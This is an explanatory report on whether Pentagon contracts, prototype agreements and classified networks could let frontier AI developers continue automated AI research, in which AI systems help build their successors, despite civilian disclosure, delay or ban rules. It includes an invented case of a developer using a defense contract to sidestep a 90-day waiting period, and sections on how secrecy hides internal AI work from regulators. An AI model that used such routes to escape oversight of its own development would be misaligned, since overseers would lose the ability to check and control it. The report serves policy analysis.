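# Defense contracts and civilian limits on AI research

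## Limits on automated AI research and how the military buys AI

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done mostly by AI systems, which can include training their own successors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), moved quickly toward it during 2026. Some legislators and some of the developers' own executives want rules that would make companies disclose, slow or stop this research. A few disclosure rules are already law.

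Frontier developers also work for intelligence agencies and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). Some of the civilian rules that limit AI research do not apply where they conflict with federal contracts, or exclude national security work. This raises the question of whether a developer could use a military contract to continue research that those rules restrict.

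### What AI systems now do in AI research

Writers on the subject often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applied it to "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and wrote that the process had begun across the industry. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI developer, so he was writing about his own industry.

"Automated AI research" covers very different activities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November follow-up essay that describes the range. At the mundane end are things developers have done for years, such as having models write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei thinks AI cannot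 do this yet but may be able to soon. Any rule has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes, and a good deal of ordinary programming will be close to that line wherever it falls.

A successor model is the next, more capable model, which an existing one helps to build. Most of this help comes through internal use, in which the developer runs its own model inside the company, for research among other things, whether or not it ever releases that model. A law that applies only when a product reaches customers can fail to cover internal use at all.

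The early evidence came from benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about the most the test can measure fifteen months later. But a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much faster a company's researchers work, and measuring that requires the company's internal figures.

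In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and how labs allocate their computing power. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that, by the company's estimate, its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% five or six months earlier. Even so, Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and ran no part of it entirely alone. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month.

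The 26% figure warrants some caution because Anthropic's own models did the rating, using a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and the work Claude leads may be more routine than the rest.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks,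 and is 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size, and if the true figure is near the bottom of the range, the change is much less dramatic.

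METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration under way at the time. This is a problem for anyone drafting a disclosure rule, which depends heavily on the developer's own account. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The autumn's figures only partly improve on that, because they cover a single developer, which chose to give METR access and decided what to redact.

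### Disclosure, delay and bans

A civilian limit is a rule in ordinary legislation or regulation that requires a developer to disclose, delay or refrain from some AI research. Restricted research is automated AI research that such a rule covers.

The mildest limit on automated AI research is a duty to disclose. The developer may do the research when and how it likes, but must tell a regulator or the public something about the work, its risks or any incidents. Rules of this type, including California's SB 53, are in force.

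A required delay goes further. For a set period, the developer may not use its newest model to help build the next one, though it may use the model for other things. So far this is only a proposal, and the best-known version is Amodei's, which calls for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Researchers could keep working with older models during the delay, so the developer would lose only the newest model's advantage over the previous one.

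How much time this would gain is disputed. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the race stopped altogether, calculates the effect of a 14-day wait. If six generations of models remain before a company loses the ability to stop its own AI, and no progress happens during the waits, the delays add up to 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, 90-day waits would add up to about a year and a half, which is much longer but still only a postponement.

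Bans, which would forbid the research outright or until some condition holds, are also only proposals. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader bill that would ban artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

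Companies' own promises are separate from civilian limits, and a company can change them without a defense contract. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic has since adopted its own 14-day wait, which falls well short of what its chief executive recommends for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure.

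A defense contract matters most when a law exempts national security work. Such an exemption excludes military, intelligence or federal government work from the law, and its effect depends on the kind of limit the law sets. In a disclosure law, it allows some research to stay undisclosed. In a law that requires a delay, it gives the contract holder a head start of up to the full waiting period. Under a ban, exempt work would be the only lawful way to do the research, so companies would have a strong reason to seek it.

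### How the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon usually buys goods and services through procurement contracts. These follow extensive rules, chiefly the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the department's own supplement to it, which cover how officials advertise the work, run a competition, settle a price and audit the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) put the department's spending on purchases and research at more than $300 billion a year, most of it under such rules.

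A prototype agreement, which pays a company to develop and test something new, is exempt from most procurement rules. It belongs to a class of deals that the law calls "other transactions," and it binds both sides as a contract does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the usual requirements on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing don't apply, but those on ethics and national security do. Officials can choose a company based on a white paper or an oral pitch, without a formal request for proposals.

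The law has one provision for other-transaction agreements for research and another for prototypes. As of December 2024, prototype projects above $500 million required notice to Congress and a written finding by the department's leadership that the work was essential to critical national security objectives. The Pentagon recorded 496 other-transaction actions in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, and it used prototype agreements for its July 2025 awards to AI developers.

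A prototype project must serve defense. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) defines this as direct relevance to the mission effectiveness of the department's personnel, or to improving the platforms, systems, components or materials that the armed forces use or that the department plans to acquire or develop. If the department awarded the prototype competitively and the company completes it, the department can give the company a production deal without a new competition, so a small early agreement can be worth much more than its face value.

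These deals are less visible than procurement contracts, but officials must still enter prototype agreements in the federal procurement database, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. The department also sends Congress an annual report on its use of these agreements.

A prototype agreement is exempt from rules about how the government buys. It does not release the company from laws about how it may develop AI, any more than from tax or labor law. A civilian limit on AI research still applies to work under such an agreement unless the limit itself contains an exception or another law overrides it.

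A classified contract is one that the company cannot carry out without access to classified information, which the government protects because its release could damage national security. Both procurement contracts and prototype agreements may be classified. The public may know that a classified contract exists, who holds it and what it costs without learning anything about the work.

Employees who handle classified information need a security clearance. The government grants it after a background investigation, and it allows access to information up to a certain level, such as secret or top secret. Within that limit, employees may see only the information they need for their jobs. The company also needs its own clearance.

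The computing has to happen on a classified network, which the government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. Analysts can't use a commercial AI model through a website there, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network or on cloud servers that the government has approved for the purpose.

### An invented case

Suppose a law requires developers to wait 90 days after training a model before using it to help build the next one. A developer finishes training its newest model on March 1, so it must wait until May 30. On March 2, it signs a prototype agreement with the Pentagon to build research agents, which are AI systems that plan machine-learning experiments, write training code and judge the results. It starts using the newest model to build them that same day. The law may or may not contain a national security exemption. Without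 the contract, using the model this way in the company's own research program would clearly break the law.

The case is made up. It depicts no real company, and it rests on no report of a developer doing this.

The head start could be valuable. If METR's central estimate is right and holds for developers generally, they now make about as much progress in 90 days as they did in six months a year earlier, at least on tasks that a computer can grade. The contract would give its holder three months' use of the better model. The holder's lead would be smaller than the full 90 days of progress, because competitors who obey the law still have their older models.

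In the company-machines version, all the work runs in the developer's own data centers. The engineers are the same as in February, they need no clearance if the work involves no secrets, and the main change is who pays. An inspector with the right legal powers could visit and read the logs. The dispute would then be mostly over how to interpret the law, namely whether building research agents for the Pentagon counts as helping to build the developer's next model and, if it does, whether the law excuses it.

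In the classified-network version, the developer installs its newest model on a government-approved system, and cleared staff build the agents there. The wording of the law is the same, but compliance is much harder to check. A state regulator or outside evaluator without a clearance cannot read the logs, and the developer may not be free to describe them. The move also limits the developer's own work, because fewer of its people can take part and the network may have far less computing power than training a frontier model requires.

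The return-flow version adds a step, in which models, methods or findings from contract work pass back into the developer's commercial products. If the agents discover a better way to train models in April, and the developer immediately uses it on its next commercial release, then the newest model has helped to build its successor during the waiting period through the Pentagon's project.

Return flow is possible from either location, but it is easier from the company's own machines, where an engineer only has to remember what worked. Material from a classified network would first have to pass a security review, where officials look for secrets and have no particular reason to look for breaches of a 90-day rule.

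The contract would give the developer a commercial advantage through return flow from the classified work to its commercial work. Return flow matters less if the delay is meant to give people time to understand and control a model before it builds a stronger one. In that case, the reason for the delay also applies to a successor that the agents train on a classified network, even if no customer ever uses it.

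## How the leading AI developers became defense contractors

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules would have barred it from signing the contract in the invented case. By the summer of 2026, the Pentagon had agreements to run models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on its classified networks. It was also removing Anthropic's models from those networks because Anthropic insisted on two limits on military use of its technology.

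Some of these deals let an agency use a finished model. In others, the developer adapted a model for the customer, often by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. A deal can also pay for new research, such as work on better training methods or on the next model. A limit on automated AI research would not restrict an agency's use of a finished model to summarize reports, however much the agency pays. Adaptation is less clear, because it is a kind of training and AI agents can do some of the work.

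### The end of the bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the activities it prohibited for their high risk of physical harm. The company then replaced it with a version that still barred customers from using its service to harm anyone, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped the general ban on military work. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change, which OpenAI had not announced.

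OpenAI's first explanation was that it wanted a clearer, more readable policy. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later added that the company hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. That project involved some research, but on defending computer systems rather than building better AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in AI safety, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, and that much weapons development is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support military operations as long as its work didn't count as developing weapons, and OpenAI's later deals support both readings.

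In November 2024, Meta made Llama, its family of downloadable models, available to US defense and security agencies and their contractors. The company's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named fourteen partners but gave no price. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI, a data company, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

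Meta was therefore supplying an existing model, which other companies adapted. A contractor can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own machines without Meta's engineers, so Meta may know very little about the work. Meta's position differs from that of a developer whose own staff do research under contract.

Anthropic reached the military the same month through Palantir and Amazon. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies, announced with Anthropic on November 7 that the agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside its software, on Amazon's cloud. The arrangement covered existing models, and the companies did not disclose its value. Palantir's technology chief promoted it by citing an insurer that had used the same software with Claude to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours.

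The Claude models ran on a system accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, IL6 is for information classified up to secret, and IL7 is for more tightly restricted data.

On December 4, 2024, less than eleven months after dropping its ban, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, to improve the systems that detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. Anduril (2024) said that the models would be trained on its library of data about drone threats and operations, which makes this a case of adaptation. Neither company gave a price.

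The Anduril deal tested what remained of OpenAI's weapons ban. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the work as protecting US military personnel, and shooting down a drone is among the most defensive kinds of military work. A model that helps soldiers respond to a lethal threat within seconds is still part of a fighting system, and Suchman had said in January that contributing to such systems while claiming no involvement in weapons would be disingenuous.

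Google took longer to reverse itself because it had made a more public promise. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, the company did not renew the contract and made pledges that included not developing weapons, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the section of its AI principles titled "AI applications we will not pursue," which had covered weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).

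In a blog post published that day, *Responsible AI*, Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google did not mention the deleted pledge. It did say it would consider whether a project required custom research and development or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. This is close to the distinction between new research and the use of an existing model, but Google presents it as a factor to consider rather than a limit on its work.

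### Custom models and the first Pentagon awards

In June 2025, Anthropic announced models built only for national security customers. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The models refuse fewer requests involving classified information and are better at interpreting intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter most to the agencies. Anthropic said it had put them through the same safety tests as its other models.

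Claude Gov is an adapted version of Claude, but it is hard to tell how much Anthropic changed. Anthropic described what the models do better but not how it trained them, so they could be lightly adjusted versions of Claude or the product of substantial extra training. The company also allowed only people who work in classified environments to use them, which prevents most outside researchers from testing them.

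OpenAI received its first Pentagon award on June 16, 2025, ten days after Anthropic's announcement. It was a prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop "frontier AI capabilities" for combat and office work. At the start, the Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998, about 1% of that maximum.

Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the agreement's short schedule, which was due to end in July 2026, with big Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised values but guarantee little money. The federal contract record republished by HigherGov, last modified in March 2026, lists only about $2 million committed and a later end date of June 2027. The Pentagon may also be paying OpenAI under other agreements, which this record would not include.

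Even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in mid-2025. Sums of this size give a developer little reason to reorganize its research around the Pentagon, but an exemption from a civilian limit would give it a stronger one.

The money came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation, but a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI would prototype semi-autonomous agents for mundane tasks that people had been doing. OpenAI announced a pilot program to find and test uses of frontier AI in the department, starting with administrative work. It separately offered governments custom models for national security "on a limited basis." By these accounts, the agreement was mainly for new applications of existing models, adapted where necessary.

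An OpenAI official said in June that every use had to comply with the company's policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. However, the agreement explicitly covered "warfighting". Eighteen months earlier, the company had prohibited customers from using its models for "military and warfare" purposes.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a larger round of awards, worth up to $200 million each, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was probably the one already announced in June, because the office had said then that partnerships with other developers would follow within weeks. The four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which AI agents carry out a series of connected tasks.

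Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, though it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection. After the award, xAI introduced a product line, Grok for Government, named after its main model. Unlike Google and OpenAI, xAI did not first have to abandon a well-known pledge against military work.

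Anthropic gave the most detail about its award. Under a two-year agreement, it would work with the department to find where AI could help most, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data," which means adapting an existing model. It would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. That work could involve some new research, but on threats rather than on how to build a stronger model.

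The same agreement provided for Anthropic and the department to exchange technical insights, performance data and operational feedback. If Anthropic used any of this to improve its commercial products, that would be the ordinary kind of return flow that occurs whenever a company learns from a demanding customer. It is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic would do so.

None of the July announcements describes paying a developer to train its next frontier model. Still, "frontier AI capabilities" is loose enough to include a good deal of research, and a press release is weak evidence of what a contract allows. The contracts are better evidence, but The Intercept had to sue to get them, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

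### GenAI.mil

Most people at the Pentagon access commercial AI through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), all tools on the portal have IL5 certification, so staff may use them with sensitive information but not classified information.

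Two months later, OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would add a custom version of ChatGPT to the platform for tasks such as summarizing policy documents and drafting contracting papers. Staff waited more than six months for it. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but dropped it after the dispute with Anthropic.

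The portal mainly offers existing models, adapted to government security rules and office routines. OpenAI has said that data processed there stays inside the government's systems and that it will not use this data to train or improve its public or commercial models. The promise rules out one way for defense work to feed back into civilian products, but it covers only data. OpenAI's engineers can still learn from running a product for a customer with three million potential users.

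GenAI.mil would be a poor place to do automated AI research. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that the portal had no API, which would let other software use a model, and that building agents there was impossible. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

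The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives a more positive account, reporting more than 1.3 million users in the portal's first five months and "hundreds of thousands of agents." The two accounts may be using the word "agent" differently. The official count might include a saved set of instructions for filling in travel forms, which is far less capable than a program that designs and runs machine-learning experiments.

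### Commercial models on classified networks

Until February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the systems where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). That month, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose, a Pentagon condition that Anthropic had refused.

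OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27 and described it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes," subject to restrictions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes decisions. Khlaaf had anticipated roughly this standard of legality two years earlier, though OpenAI maintains that its restrictions are stronger than those in any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

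The agreement covers the use of OpenAI's models and technical help. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and will not supply versions without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist the government, and cleared safety researchers follow the work. The agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

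OpenAI therefore already has a model on an approved system and cleared staff to work with it, both of which the classified-network version of the invented case requires. The published terms do not include building research agents or training a successor model. Adding that work would take a further agreement or a generous reading of this one.

Google followed on April 27 by amending its existing Pentagon contract to allow classified work and give the department API access, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies this as the $200 million contract. The terms are reportedly looser than OpenAI's, according to Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

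This too is an agreement to use an existing model, but API access lets the Pentagon's programmers build their own software on top of Gemini, including agents, without asking Google to develop anything. If they built research agents this way, the government would be doing the research and Google would only be supplying the model.

In early May, the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy commercial AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. Oracle joined soon afterward, so later reports, including The American Bazaar's, list eight. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7).

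The Department of War described the purpose as "lawful operational use" and spoke of combining data, understanding complex situations and helping commanders decide. It did not mention new research or sums of money. Several of the eight companies are included mainly for their chips or cloud services, both of which a classified network needs to run a large model. The same computing equipment could in principle support training, but the department did not say in its announcement how much of it there is.

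Neither Anthropic nor Meta signed. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported that users of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the program Google left in 2018, were by then working with ChatGPT and Grok. A federal judge had ruled in August that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal, but a second case was still before an appeals court.

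### Meta, xAI and the overall position

Meta still mostly supplies models that other companies install. It extended access to Llama to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Governments can host Llama at various levels of classification and fine-tune it on their own secret data. Meta was also working directly with the Army on a pilot to speed up equipment repairs, and with Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers. The Anduril work is new product development, but in augmented and virtual reality rather than frontier AI models.

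xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which explains why the Pentagon's May list names SpaceX and not xAI. The supplier's name changed again in August. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, attributes Grok for Government to "Starshield AI." Starshield is also SpaceX's brand for satellite services to governments.

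OpenAI also signed its June 2025 agreement through OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The company named in a contract may therefore not be the one that trains the model, and a regulator looking for a developer's defense work would have to search under several names.

The table gives each developer's main arrangements. Where it lists no ceiling, the parties did not announce one.

| Company | Date | Customer | Ceiling value | Classified access, as last reported |
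|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 (prototype agreement); February 2026 (classified agreement) | Pentagon | $200 million for the prototype agreement | Yes, under agreements covering IL6 and IL7 |
| Google | July 2025; amended April 2026 | Pentagon | $200 million | Yes, under agreements covering IL6 and IL7 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | July 2025 (award); February 2026 (classified agreement) | Pentagon | $200 million for the award | Yes, under agreements covering IL6 and IL7 |
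| Anthropic | November 2024 (through Palantir and Amazon); July 2025 (prototype agreement) | Intelligence and defense agencies; Pentagon | $200 million for the prototype agreement | By September 10, 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to move the rest that month |
| Meta | November 2024 | US agencies and their contractors | None announced | Indirect: agencies and contractors can install Llama on classified systems |

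## Three answers to whether contracts would undo the limits

None of the announced agreements openly pays a developer to train its next frontier model. People disagree about whether a future agreement could do so while the law restricted that work, and they give three main answers. Some expect defense contracts to let restricted research continue much as before. Others expect very little of it to be done under those contracts. A third group thinks the government should be free to commission such research, whatever rules apply to companies' own projects.

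Hardly anyone has argued for these positions with automated AI research in mind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It proposes many policies for governing automated AI research, but its main text does not discuss defense contracts. Each position therefore relies heavily on arguments about related subjects, such as surveillance, weapons testing and early access to new models.

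### Contracts would let the research continue

On this view, a developer facing a ban or a waiting period could continue the affected research under a defense contract. This would require an exemption broad enough to cover the research and enough secrecy to keep outsiders from judging whether it qualified. The developer and the Pentagon would also both have to want the arrangement.

Critics of the EU's AI Act have argued that military exemptions are broader than they look. While governments were still negotiating the act, one draft excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes." The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a nonprofit in The Hague, objected to this wording in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper that seven other groups endorsed. ECNL argued that "exclusively" restricts the exemption less than it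 appears to, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will only ever have a national security use. Its example was NSO Group's spyware Pegasus, which was nominally a national security product, but which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused there too.

ECNL concluded that a blanket exemption could allow even systems that the act prohibits to be "resuscitated" or "recycled" for national security. It also pointed out that the draft left unclear whether the exemption covered systems that a company builds without a government order, in the hope of selling them to a military. If it did, a developer could begin restricted research first and look for a contract later.

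ECNL worried mainly about surveillance, especially systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Its point about purpose applies at least as strongly to automated research. Unlike a face-recognition system, which has a typical use, research agents that plan experiments and write training code can improve a model for any use. A developer could therefore honestly describe the same work as a Pentagon project or as product development.

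*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military's use of commercial AI, suggests that governments may need to "insulate military AI systems" from commercial general-purpose models because adversaries could exploit the personal data in those models' training sets. Separation also matters for the civilian limits. Without it, the exempt model and the commercial model are largely the same, so permission to improve the exempt model also allows improvements to the commercial one.

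Defense contracts would add military secrecy to research that is already hard to see from outside the company. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, where governance "appears absent." *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that regulators struggle to oversee these systems because all the evidence about them is under the company's control. There are no users' complaints, researchers' tests or competitors' scrutiny, as there are for a product on sale. The paper adds that only oversight could compel the company to share what it knows, but regulators can't ask for the records of a system they don't know exists.

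A defense contract adds official secrecy. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and that the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. In their view, loopholes in the rules on military AI "reinforce secrecy and sidestep critical questions." Other countries have similar problems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defense, partly because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, whose absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence."

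A regulator might then not know that the research was happening or that a contract covered it. This is an inference from two separate literatures, since Kwon and Casper wrote about companies and Toh and Ayoub mostly about battlefield systems. No one seems to have a good estimate of how likely hidden work is, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by people who take the danger very seriously, lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects as an open question.

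The developer's motive would be to gain time and possibly intellectual property. Toh and Ayoub note that prototype agreements give contractors more leeway to keep the intellectual property in technology that the government paid them to develop. They object because this can raise the government's costs and slow repairs. In AI research, this leeway could also make return flow legal, because a developer that owned a training method it had discovered under contract could use the method in its next commercial model, unless the government classified it.

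The Pentagon would gain a stronger model sooner, and critics doubt that it would insist on civilian rules. After the July 2025 awards, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, that there were signals of "much faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes" in place since the 1980s. DefenseScoop added that some research and development contracts might not require testing or risk assessments. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards makes national security failures worse.

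Khlaaf is concerned with whether the military's AI is safe to use. The argument about contracts extends this concern with the assumption that an agency willing to skip its own checks would be unlikely to hold a supplier to a state's 90-day delay. That is plausible but far from certain, because an agency may drop its own rule to move faster and still refuse to help a company get around a state's.

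The government and the companies sometimes deal with each other privately. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies proposed ways to keep federal contracts coming. This is evidence that both sides like confidentiality, but not that they would use it to escape a limit, since the measures were for safety.

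Chan and colleagues come closest to describing the mechanism when they warn that badly designed tools for slowing AI could let a government "slow R&D at all but a favored company." An exemption for contract holders would do this if officials gave a contract to only one developer.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a more drastic version, in which the US government gathers frontier development into a single project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If the project took most of the computing power needed for frontier training, it could in effect ban such training anywhere else, without formally nationalizing the companies.

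*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a milder plan, a partnership of companies and allied governments under US leadership. The partnership could eventually take over the largest training runs, which might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Under either plan, the state restricts companies' independent frontier research and sponsors such research elsewhere as parts of one policy. A developer's researchers might continue much the same work under a new employer.

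### Contracts would carry little of it

This position has fewer declared supporters, and the best support for it comes from proposals to limit AI development in general. It starts from the idea that a law can regulate the whole company instead of particular products. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so they can examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks for regulators.

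*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement." Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. They suggest closer oversight of data centers that run automated AI research as well.

In the invented case, such evaluators would already know the developer's computing resources and staff well by March 2. Without reading anything classified, they could notice that a large share of the chips and several of the best researchers had left the ordinary program, and they could at least ask why. The weakest point in this part of the argument is that nobody may be required to answer them.

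A limit could also be worded to apply whether the Pentagon or a bank is paying. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* does this by regulating activities. It presumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if the work exceeds the treaty's limits and the treaty's agency has not authorized it. The treaty is only a draft, but if adopted it would also bind the governments that joined it, which an ordinary law with a national security exemption may not do.

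A law can exempt some work and still try to control what comes out of it. The EU draft that ECNL criticized would have brought a military system back under the act if anyone used it for another purpose. That rule would cover a complete model moved to commercial use, but it would do much less to stop an engineer from reusing a training technique they remember. ECNL also cited a ruling by the EU's highest court that a national security purpose does not, by itself, exempt member states from EU law.

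Congress could also put limits on the Pentagon as a customer. In October 2026, Allison McManus argued in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* for adding rules on the Pentagon's development of AI to the annual defense bill. McManus writes about safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Requiring the Pentagon to respect civilian limits when it hires a developer would be a fairly small further step.

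A broad exemption would still matter little if the Pentagon didn't want to buy this kind of research. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to buy software by default either through a process that treats everything it buys as a commercial product or through other-transaction agreements. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) quotes the department's January 2026 strategy memo, which calls for systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity." If the department expects to switch to another company's model as soon as a better one appears, it has little reason to finance the next model, particularly when private investors are already doing so.

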